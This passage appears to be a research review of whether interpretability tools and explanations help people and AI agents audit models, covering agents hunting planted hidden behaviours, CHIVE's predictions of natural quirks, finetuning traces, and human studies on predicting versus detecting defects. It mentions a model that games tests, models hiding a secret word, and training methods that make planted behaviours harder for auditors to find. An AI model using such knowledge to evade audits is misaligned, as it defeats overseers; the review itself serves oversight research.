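Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour, without asking the agent to find it. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's success rate, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. People similarly missed information in the data-bug displays.

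The agent sometimes hardly used a tool; for example, it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where it could have. Other tools distracted it from methods that worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many used those questions to pursue suspicions the summaries had raised. Altering activations to increase honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

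In other cases, the agent saw the right evidence but failed to interpret it. One model wrote programs that passed particular tests without solving the underlying problem. The sparse autoencoder displayed a label about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Checking whether a tool displays relevant evidence overestimates how much the tool helps, because a judge who already knows the answer will easily see why such a label matters, while an investigator has to think of the answer first.

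### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what a tool should find, but they don't have that answer in advance for real defects. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that collects behaviours nobody planted, using mostly real conversations between people and chatbots.

The system samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model reads them and flags anything unexpected. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, samples 30 new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

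For one prompt, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, had to explain code containing a function named randomNum. The function took two numbers called "max" and "min", and with the inputs 10 and 2 it could return anything from 2 to 11. Gemma misdescribed this range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names caused the mistake, although they had no effect on what the code did.

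The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 points or less, and discarded anything in between. The wide gap guards against chance. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 responses has a standard deviation of about 13 points even if the edit does nothing. The false claims came from edits the agent had considered promising enough to test, so they weren't obviously wrong. The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results they couldn't reproduce.

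A second language model, the predictor, saw a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. This task is counterfactual simulation with edits chosen to investigate a surprising behaviour. In some conditions, the predictor could also call a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder up to five times. These tools only let it read activations, because letting it change the prompt would have revealed the answer.

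The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
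| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls or showing more tokens didn't help, nor did an overnight search by another AI model for better instructions. With Opus as the predictor, every setting tried on Gemma left the score within about 0.01 of the score without tools. These results are stronger evidence of no benefit than Hase and Bansal's null results, whose confidence intervals were wide enough to include sizeable gains.

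### What the tools changed

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became less likely to accept a claim that an edit mattered, whether or not the claim was true. Its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. If accepting a true claim counts as a hit, Opus's ability to tell true claims from false ones (d') barely changed, from about 1.26 to 1.21, but its criterion for accepting a claim rose from about 0.02 to 0.27.

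The content of the descriptions suggests why. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims, and the natural-language autoencoder explicitly linked the edited part of the prompt to the behaviour in only three (0.6%). Reading the descriptions of every token, not just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to only 1.2%. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the predictor had to guess the connection. They contained vaguer clues for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but these added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

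In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform. Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer's channel that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in the instructions for an unrelated tool. The predictor identified this source when it didn't have the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions. When given the descriptions, which were about famous streamers, it wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

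The tool did help in other cases. In one, Gemma mistook an oddity in some computer-generated code for a deliberate trick. The predictor at first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. But the descriptions contained the same wrong phrase at every token and nothing about the surrounding code, so the predictor correctly concluded instead that Gemma had memorised the association.

Karvonen and colleagues got a more encouraging result by training Qwen3-8B on CHIVE's claims to predict how edits would change its own behaviour. They then tested it on planted hints, which had played no part in the training. In one test, a user stated an opinion before asking whether somebody had behaved badly. Before training, Qwen always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% where it hadn't. Hase and Potts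 had seen no such transfer between ordinary questions and hints. However, the test question named the hint, so Qwen didn't have to notice it unprompted, and a much larger Qwen model still identified only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

### Traces of narrow training

Similar tools helped find some planted behaviours but didn't help predict natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because training a model on one narrow subject leaves traces that look out of place. For example, researchers have trained models to hint at a secret word without revealing it. An investigator can find the word by looking for an idea that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. But the cause of Gemma's coding mistake was in the prompt, so nothing looked out of place.

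*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that a model's activations can reveal what it was narrowly trained on. The researchers gave 33 narrowly trained models and their original versions the same unrelated web text, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. Even on the first five tokens, the difference indicated the subject of the training. Adding a magnified version of this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist. An AI agent given this information and allowed five questions identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

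Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time. Removing the trace made models worse at predicting their training documents, but two of the three tested models became better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The method also requires the model's original version, which an overseer may not have.

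Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training greatly weakened the traces, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing was unreliable. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four.

Their study is the clearest evidence that the result of an auditing game depends on how researchers build the test model. They trained small models in seven ways to show one of three harmless behaviours, such as favouring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, which rules out frequency as the reason some models were harder to investigate. Large differences in difficulty remained, and the training method that made one behaviour easiest to detect often did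 not do the same for another.

The most realistic method added the behaviour to the broad training that developers use to produce a chatbot, and the resulting models were usually among the hardest to investigate. Another method trained a new model on the answers of one that already had the behaviour. Activation oracles led to the right answer for these copies only 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the copies learn from natural-looking answers and so don't pick up the odd style of the original training text. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones, but a tool's success on a single planted behaviour is weak evidence that it would find others.

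### Finding a behaviour and explaining it

Traces of narrow training are probably at most part of the explanation, because the two kinds of test set different tasks. AuditBench's agent had to discover what the model was doing, whereas CHIVE's predictor already knew the behaviour and had to judge a proposed cause. A label such as "AI regulation" can help an investigator decide where to look but be useless for working out which words in a prompt caused a mistake. Neither study separated the effect of the training traces from that of the task, for example by asking CHIVE's questions about AuditBench's models.

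Some researchers argue that interpretability tools are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to suggest why a model behaved oddly. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training predated those cases, and asked for five possible causes. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are too few to settle the question, but the results suggest that once someone has noticed a strange behaviour, plausible causes are easy to find but hard to choose between.

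CHIVE can only include causes that an experimenter can confirm by editing a prompt. Developers most want interpretability tools for questions that they can't check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for important failures that behavioural tests handle badly. CHIVE doesn't answer that question directly, but tools that gave no uplift on its questions deserve little trust on questions whose answers nobody can check.

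## Studies that bear on both prediction and detection

AuditBench and CHIVE use different tasks and different models, so neither can show whether improving at one task improves performance on the other. A few studies with people measured both prediction and detection on the same model, or at least on the same materials. These studies define detection quite differently, and most do not examine whether a model relies on something it shouldn't.

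### Predicting a price and correcting it

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and published their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model that adds up weighted features.

The researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw its weights or only its output. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same price for almost every apartment in the test, so only the presentation can explain a difference between the groups. All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment, including those the two-feature model did not use.

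The first experiment split 1,250 participants into the four groups and a fifth group that had no model, with about 250 people in each. After ten practice apartments, people with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's price, saw it, and then estimated the real price themselves. The last two apartments had odd layouts. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the home, so it badly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

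The table shows how far people's guesses were from the model's price, and how far their own estimates were from it on the ten ordinary apartments.

| Model shown | Average error in predicting the model | Average distance of own estimate from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
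| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at predicting it. But on the three-bathroom apartment, both groups that saw weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price, averaging $1.38 million and $1.48 million, compared with $1.25 million and $1.36 million for the groups that saw only outputs.

The gain in prediction was much larger than the loss in correction. Calculated from the published test statistics, the gain was about 0.9 standard deviations and the loss about 0.2. In the second experiment, which repeated the first on 750 new people with prices scaled down to typical US levels, they were about 1.0 and 0.3.

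The two groups that saw the model's weights were the best and the worst of the four at predicting it, and both corrected it less than the other groups did. These results therefore don't show that predicting a model well makes people worse at catching its errors. Both groups that saw weights had a display full of numbers. General distrust of the model doesn't explain the other groups' better corrections, because people who saw only outputs kept at least as close to the model's price on ordinary apartments.

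The published version of the study (2021) defines "detecting and correcting" a mistake as noticing that a price is inaccurate and giving a better one. Participants didn't need to understand why the model had gone wrong. The researchers judged detection and correction from the price estimates alone, although in three of the four experiments they also asked how confident people were that the model had got each price right. They invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no real sale price, although few people would dispute that the model's price was too high. The first two experiments counted any difference from the model's price as a correction, even if the participant's estimate was higher.

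The other odd apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, so its sale price was known. People who saw the model's weights made larger errors on it, by about 0.4 standard deviations. People with any model did worse on this apartment than people with none, although they had done better on the ordinary apartments.

### Why the harm disappeared and came back

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. This time, visible weights did no detectable harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. People had already looked at each layout without the weights to distract them. They also saw their own first estimate while revising. Participants in the earlier experiments saw their guess of the model's price instead, which may have pulled their final answer towards that guess.

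The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model and dropped the step in which people guessed the model's price. Among the 397 people who received no further help, visible weights again reduced corrections, by about 0.35 standard deviations, so the guess can't be the whole explanation.

The other 403 people saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, the effect of visible weights disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the effect shrank by about half and was no longer significant. The warning also improved corrections overall by roughly a third of a standard deviation.

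This supports the researchers' view that the weights drew attention away from the apartment itself. The warning is limited as a remedy because it described the exact peculiarity people needed to notice. An overseer would need software that spots unusual cases, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this.

In a pilot for the third experiment, people priced each apartment, saw the model and its price, and revised their estimate before moving on to the next. Those who had seen the two-feature weights soon began to give first estimates close to the model's price, which they hadn't yet seen. They had apparently adopted $350,000 per bathroom as their own rule. If so, they could predict the model because they were using its rule themselves, which would make its mistakes harder to spot.

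Visible weights did help the researchers in this study, who designed the odd apartments by reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They acknowledge that this would have been much harder with hidden weights. Someone auditing the whole model may therefore want to see the weights, even if a person checking one price at a time is better off without them.

### The same explanations for a different task

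Buçinca and colleagues came closer to changing only the task. In their food experiments, 183 people predicted the simulated AI's answers about fat content, and 65 others answered the same questions themselves with its advice. Everyone saw similar plates as explanations for half of the 24 items and ingredient lists for the other half. The explanations' wording differed slightly between experiments because those given with advice also stated the AI's answer.

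| Measure | Predicting the AI | Deciding with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 64% with both formats | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, ingredients | 41% | 48% |
| Format that more people trusted | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Format that more people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |

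Trust and preference reversed between the tasks, while the tie in accuracy became a gap.

The tie at about 40% concerns the AI's mistakes. In the prediction task, the researchers told participants the true answer, so to score on a plate the AI had misread, participants had to predict that it would get the answer wrong. The clue was in the explanation, such as an ingredient list that named avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. When predicting, people picked up such clues equally often with both formats, so even a prediction score restricted to the AI's errors would have missed the difference between formats that appeared when people took its advice.

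Each fat question had only two possible answers, so people who answered correctly after wrong advice had rejected it. People also rejected 22% of the correct advice when shown similar plates and 19% when shown ingredient lists. If those rejections count as false alarms, sensitivity (d') is about 1.10 for similar plates and 0.83 for ingredient lists, with criteria of 0.22 and 0.46. These figures are rough because they pool many people and plates, but they suggest that similar plates made people both better at telling good advice from bad and more willing to reject advice.

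Detection here means catching a wrong answer to a factual question, and the similar plates may have helped people answer the question itself. They came with a statement of their fat content, which is useful to someone who knows little about nutrition. Most participants probably knew little, since people with no AI were right only 46% of the time. It is also unclear whether either format helped people catch more errors than advice alone. Buçinca and colleagues gave 19 people advice without explanations, but they report only that group's overall accuracy (68%, compared with 74% for people who saw explanations).

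The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while making decisions with the AI's advice. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. The researchers suspect that talking made these participants examine the explanations closely, which the prediction task also forces people to do. If so, an oversight test that makes people justify every answer may overestimate how carefully they would read explanations at work.

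### A map that gives the answer away

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave 42 people with machine-learning experience a prediction task and a task closer to detection. They tested SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM saliency maps, along with an "oracle" map that they drew using simple rules to point towards the right answer. If people can't use even the oracle map, a more faithful saliency method is unlikely to help them.

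In the model selection task, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one of them with cars, vans and trucks labelled as the target, so it was really a car detector. After seeing 32 examples with both networks' outputs, participants decided which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 images and which they would deploy in three situations. In the counterfactual simulation task, they predicted whether blurring a patch that covered 36% of an image would change the output of the properly trained network.

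Some groups saw maps only with the examples, and others saw them with the questions too. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Map | Shown with | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad | Examples | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and questions | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | Examples | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Grad-CAM | Examples and questions | 66.7 | 58.3 |
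| Oracle | Examples | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Oracle | Examples and questions | 75.6 | 68.1 |

None of the differences from the group without maps was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The closest to significance was the *fall* to 48.9% with SmoothGrad.

These null results are weak evidence about SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, because each group had only five to seven people. The uncertainty is also larger than the published margins of about ten points. Those margins match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, but each participant gave 12 or 15 answers, and one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together.

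In the model selection task, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated the right answer, but people shown those maps were right only three-quarters of the time. They interpreted the highlighting in widely varying ways. People also didn't make full use of the information in the data-bug displays, which the SimEvals agent read perfectly.

Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the networks in their own words, which is the closest this study came to asking for a defect. They conclude that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately. The counts give little support for that:

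| Behaviour mentioned | No map | Real maps | Oracle map |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network mistakes cars for buses or trains | 1 of 6 | 3 of 24 | 5 of 12 |
| Blurring doesn't change a "no bus or train" output | 5 of 6 | 3 of 24 | 4 of 12 |

The improvement with the oracle map in the first row could easily be chance (exact test, p ≈ 0.6). The drop with real maps in the second row is much harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.002), though the comparison was chosen after the fact. Five of the six people without maps noticed a simple regularity in the outputs, but most people with maps missed it. Instead, some of those who saw Grad-CAM maps offered elaborate theories about camera angles and streaks of similar colour.

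How people used the maps may partly explain this. When the maps came only with the examples, 39% of people mentioned matching a question to similar examples, compared with 6% when the maps came with the questions too. In the latter case, people mostly described reading each map by itself, which makes patterns across images hard to notice.

### Changing an output without being able to predict it

People can also show that they understand a model by editing an input to change its output. The hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues measured this ability alongside prediction. In the full results for the more complex of its two models, performance on the two tasks corresponded poorly. Each group had about 25 people, and the editing scores come from test rounds without explanations.

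| Explanation seen in training rounds | Outputs predicted | Average fall in confidence | Outputs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a simple imitation model | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| The same highlights plus word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

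The group with word lists did best at editing but had the lowest prediction score. Compared with no explanation, the estimated effect of word lists on prediction was −1.7 points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +3.6). This estimate is fairly precise, unlike many null results on explanations, so a large gain is unlikely. Word lists raised confidence by 14.3 points (interval 8.7 to 19.9).

The comparison favours editing in one respect. People guessed each output before they saw its explanation, so Arora and colleagues combined guesses from the training and test rounds into one prediction score. That score includes guesses made before participants had learned much, whereas the editing scores given here don't include early attempts. Still, participants had many chances to learn, as they made 7.5 edits per review on average and saw the model respond to about 225 different texts.

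Editing is close to detection, though not the same. The rules forbade changes to the guest's experience of the hotel, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a complaint about a rude receptionist. A successful edit therefore showed that the model relied on wording unrelated to the stay. An overseer who can make such an edit has found evidence of a possible defect. Arora and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone considered the reliance objectionable, and they had no model without it for comparison.

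For the simpler model in the study, the explanation helped participants mainly while it was on screen. When they could see the model's actual weights, they reversed 37% of its outputs, compared with 8% for people without explanations. After the weights were removed, the figures were 16% and 15%. A test that hides the explanation could therefore fail to measure most of its value to an overseer.

Arora and colleagues recommend that future studies use editing tasks instead of simulatability. Their results support adding editing tasks, since these showed differences between the explanation formats and prediction tasks didn't. To study oversight, researchers would still need to ask participants what they had found and whether it was a problem.

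### SmoothGrad in two studies

Some explanation methods, such as SmoothGrad, have been tested for prediction and detection in separate studies. When Colin and colleagues showed SmoothGrad maps for a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, people predicted its outputs 9 to 15 percentage points more accurately, depending on the round. When Adebayo and colleagues showed SmoothGrad maps for a network with a spurious feature, people didn't reject the network. The two studies differ in almost every respect, so they don't prove that prediction gains fail to carry over to detection.

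| | Husky study | Spurious-feature study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict "husky" or "wolf" | Rate whether to recommend the model for deployment |
| Scoring | Right or wrong | 1 to 5, with no correct answer for an individual |
| Flaw | Background used to identify both animals | Artificial feature tied to one class |
| Images | Two kinds of animal, with half the outputs wrong | Ten dog breeds |
| Maps during the task | Hidden | Available |
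| Sound model for comparison | No | Yes |
| Participants | Online workers, paid $1.40 for 5 to 8 minutes | 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model |

Any of these could explain the different results. A background is large and appears in every photograph, while a feature tied to one breed in ten may be absent from most of the images a person sees. Inexperience is a less likely reason for the weaker result, because many of the people who rated models for deployment had trained one themselves.

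The findings also conflict less than the summary suggests. SmoothGrad lowered the flawed model's rating among people who hadn't been warned about spurious features, though not enough for them to reject it. Both studies are consistent with people learning something about a flaw from the maps but not being convinced that it matters.

Im and colleagues used SmoothGrad for both kinds of task with the same people. Scores on counterfactual simulation were 6 to 8 points higher with SmoothGrad than with no map. On model selection, they were 12 points higher with SmoothGrad in one group and 19 points lower in the other. The groups were too small for these results to be conclusive.

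### How the results line up

Three studies from earlier sections also belong in the comparison: the human experiments by Chen and colleagues, the forbidden-feature test by Nofshin and colleagues, and the study in which Baer and colleagues asked people to name the AI's rule.

In the table, "No" means that the two scores would lead to different conclusions about the formats. The apartment study is the only one in which the best display for prediction also made detection worse. In the other rows marked "No", different formats scored best on prediction and detection, or the formats differed on only one of the two scores. Most of the detection tasks involved wrong outputs, faulty training data or editing. Only Nofshin and colleagues' experiment and the SmoothGrad comparison involved detecting a feature that the model should not have used. The groups in Nofshin and colleagues' experiment were small,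 and the SmoothGrad comparison combines two unrelated studies.

| Study | Formats | Prediction result | Detection result | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Visible or hidden weights, two or eight features | Visible two-feature weights clearly best | Visible weights reduced correction of a large pricing error in three of four experiments | No |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Similar examples, ingredient lists | Tie at 64% | Similar examples 15 points better when the AI was wrong | No |
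| Arora and colleagues | Highlighted words, word lists | No format helped | Word lists more than doubled the share of outputs people could reverse | No |
| Chen and colleagues | LIME, SHAP, GAM | LIME best | SHAP and GAM best at revealing a data bug | No |
| Nofshin and colleagues | Attributions with different properties | Stable attributions better | Faithful attributions best for spotting a forbidden feature | No |
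| Baer and colleagues | Highlighted regions, fully correct | 23 of 51 people predicted well | 12 of those 23 named the right pattern | Partly |
| Colin and colleagues; Adebayo and colleagues | SmoothGrad | 9 to 15 points better on a flawed model | Flawed model rated one point lower but not rejected | Partly |
| Im and colleagues | SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, oracle maps | No significant gain | No significant gain in choosing the better model | Too few people to tell |

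## Why the two scores come apart, and how to test the link

The invented loan model is simple enough that we can use arithmetic to show how someone can predict it well and still miss its defect. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications in a good year. 300 applicants earn less than $30,000, 120 earn between $30,000 and $60,000, and 580 earn more. Half of the middle group are women, so the model rejects 300 people for their income and 60 for their sex.

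One participant in a simulation test believes that the model rejects anyone who earns less than $30,000 and ignores everything else. He predicts 940 of 1,000 outputs correctly, or 94%, but doesn't know that the model also rejects women in the middle income group. Another participant knows this, but thinks the group starts at $20,000. She wrongly expects the model to approve the 100 men who earn between $20,000 and $30,000, so she scores 90%. She therefore ranks below him on the test, although only she could report the discrimination.

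### How little a defect can affect a prediction score

On most items, a defective model does exactly what it would have done without the defect. Someone who learns about the defect and nothing else has no reason to change those predictions, so any gain has to come from the remaining items:

Gain in simulation accuracy ≤ items whose output the defect changes ÷ all test items

For the 1,000 applicants, learning about the defect can raise accuracy by at most 60 ÷ 1,000, or six percentage points. An explanation that also taught people the income limits could raise accuracy further, but the extra gain would be unrelated to the defect.

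Short tests make this worse. If a participant predicts the model's decisions on 16 randomly chosen applications, as in some of Hase and Bansal's tests, there is a 37% chance that none of them is from a middle-income woman (0.94¹⁶). With 32 applications, the chance is still 14%.

Balancing the test between the model's correct and incorrect outputs helps a little. Suppose the model is wrong about 170 of the 1,000 applicants, including 40 of the 60 women, because those 40 would have repaid. Balancing would then raise the share of items that involve the defect from 6% to about 13%. This works only because the defect causes many errors. If most of the women would have defaulted, the model would be right about them, and balancing could remove some of the useful items.

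A score above 94% on random applications would be good evidence of knowledge, because it requires correctly predicting the rejection of at least one of these women. People seldom score that high. The best group average with Grad-CAM in the husky scenario was about 86%. At that level, the score alone proves that someone noticed a defect's effects only if the defect changes more than 14% of the outputs.

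### Choosing items that expose the defect

An experimenter can raise the limit by editing applications. For example, the model approves a man who earns $45,000 but rejects the same application when the sex entry is changed to "female". The table shows how the two participants' scores change as the test includes more items like this.

| Share of items whose output the defect changes | Believes only income matters | Knows about the bias, wrong income limit |
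|---|---|---|
| 6% (random applicants) | 94% | 90% |
| 25% | 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The ranking reverses once about one item in ten exposes the defect. In the last row, only someone who expects the model to reject these women can do well on the prediction test, so it is effectively a detection test.

The experimenter has to know which feature to edit. That is easy for someone who planted the defect, but an overseer with an unfamiliar model doesn't know where to look. A form with 40 entries also has 780 pairs of entries, and a defect may appear only for certain combinations, as the bank's does for sex and income. If the overseer already suspects sex, editing that entry and running the model is enough to check, as with the hospital tag.

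Targeted items are therefore most useful in the laboratory, for comparing explanation formats on known defects. These comparisons do not test whether the best-performing format would also help people find a defect that nobody suspects.

### Causes that better test items won't remove

A person can predict a model's every output and still miss that it discriminates through a proxy. After the bank deletes the sex entry, its retrained model rejects middle earners who work short hours. A participant who learns that rule predicts every output correctly. If she then learns that most people who work short hours are women, her predictions don't change, so her score can't rise on any set of items. Similarly, bars for women's colleges made the model seem more predictable to Goyal and colleagues' participants, but no less fair.

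Detection also requires a standard for what the model should do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and an AI system selects four of the men and three of the women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the minimum set by the system's provider. The overseer or her supervisor often has to decide whether to call this unfair, and the paper asks whether the provider's standard would bind her. An overseer could predict all 20 decisions and still not know whether to object, particularly since one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal.

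Detection also depends on attention. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Participants in a simulation test have much less to notice on their own, because they are shown one case and must give an answer. Overseers often watch a system passively for long periods, which people are bad at, and their employers may reward them for accepting outputs quickly. Even in a short experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that visible model weights seemed to distract people from noticing that an apartment was unusual.

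Finally, people can spot an anomaly without having a rule that predicts the model. An overseer who sees two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, one approved and one rejected, has enough reason to object, even if she has no idea what the model will do with the next application. Gaube and colleagues' examples of useful cues include unusual patterns of outputs and violations of a field's own rules, which people can notice without a general theory of the model. Similarly, investigators who find traces of a planted behaviour inside a chatbot may know what the planted training was about without being able to predict the chatbot's next reply. Baer and colleagues accept a version of this point when they describe their own prediction test as measuring one component of understanding.

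### Matching an explanation's properties to the task

If different tasks need different knowledge, it makes sense to choose the task before choosing the explanation. Nofshin and colleagues did this in the alien-themed experiment behind their forbidden-feature result. Instead of comparing named methods such as LIME and SHAP, they constructed feature attributions with particular properties:

- **Sparsity:** how few features have a score other than zero.
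- **Faithfulness:** how well the scores, multiplied by the inputs and added up, reproduce the model's outputs on nearby cases.
- **Stability:** how little the scores change between similar cases. The researchers measure instability as the largest value of (change in scores ÷ change in input) within a set distance.

Faithfulness and stability can conflict. For one artificial model, the most faithful attribution gave the first feature a score of −1.00 in one case and zero in another, while the stable version gave it −0.85 in both. If the model is forbidden to use that feature, only the faithful version shows readers that the two cases differ. The stable version better shows the general trend, which helps them predict how a changed input will affect the output.

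The researchers first ran the tasks on simulated users, which were small decision trees trained on ten examples. They tried 18 combinations of task, model and user, and chose four in which the properties made a clear difference. Human participants then studied ten worked cases and answered 30 questions. In the forbidden-feature task, they judged whether a doctor had used an alien patient's "glow" to make a diagnosis. The attribution appeared as advice from an "alien researcher".

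Faithful attributions worked best here because the model's reliance on the forbidden trait, glow, was often slight, with a true score of around 0.05. Many people sensibly checked whether the score for glow was exactly zero. This check fails with sparse attributions, which can round a small influence down to zero. One person complained that the researcher "seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples". Four people misunderstood the task and checked whether glow had the smallest score instead of whether it had any influence.

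Only 7 of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted held among all participants, though 13 held among the top half of each group. The second figure makes the simulation look more accurate than it is, because selecting people by the same score that the study compares removes much of the noise. An organisation also can't staff its oversight team only with people who turn out to have done well.

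The experiment also provides only limited evidence of a conflict between prediction and detection. Each task used different participants, and the forbidden-feature, counterfactual and forward tasks each used a different artificial model. The researchers chose these models, and many of the test questions, because they expected the properties to matter. Faithful attributions also did well in forward simulation, so detection conflicted only with counterfactual prediction. The study shows that the best explanation can depend on the task, but not how often this happens in practice.

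### What an explanation is worth for a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a more general way to start from the task, which is to value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. To specify the decision, a researcher has to state the unknown fact it depends on, the available actions, the information shown and the score for each outcome. The researcher also needs data on how the information relates to the fact.

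Suppose an overseer reviews the bank's 360 rejections, says whether each one depended on the applicant's sex, and scores one point for each correct answer. Without explanations, the overseer catches 40 of the 60 discriminatory rejections and wrongly flags 20 of the other 300. With explanations, the overseer catches 54 and wrongly flags 14.

| Decision-maker | Points out of 360 |
|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 300 |
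| People without explanations | 320 |
| People with explanations | 340 |
| Ideal decision-maker who sees the applications | 360 |

Guo and colleagues define three values, which are easy to read from this table:

- **Theoretic value** is the ideal score minus the best score from always giving the same answer: 360 − 300 = 60 points. If this is small, the task can't show whether any explanation works.
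- **Human-complementary value** is the ideal score minus the best score that an ideal decision-maker could get from people's unaided answers alone: 360 − 320 = 40 points. This is what people are still missing.
- **Behavioural value** is people's score with explanations minus their score without them: 340 − 320 = 20 points. Here the explanations delivered half of what people were missing.

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the input and the model's output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, whatever its format, because the explanation can't add information about the unknown fact. Explanations are useful only because people can't extract all of that information from the input themselves.

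That proof fits the review of single rejections, where there is one fixed model, better than it fits an audit of whole models. A flawed model and a sound one can give the same output for the same application but work differently inside, so even an ideal auditor might learn something new from an explanation that depends on those inner workings. A researcher who calculated the ceiling from inputs and outputs alone could therefore set it too low.

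Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged, with an AI's help, whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without explanations, people captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so they had plenty of room to improve. The table shows how much each display raised their accuracy.

| Display | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted by LIME | 10 | 7 to 13 |
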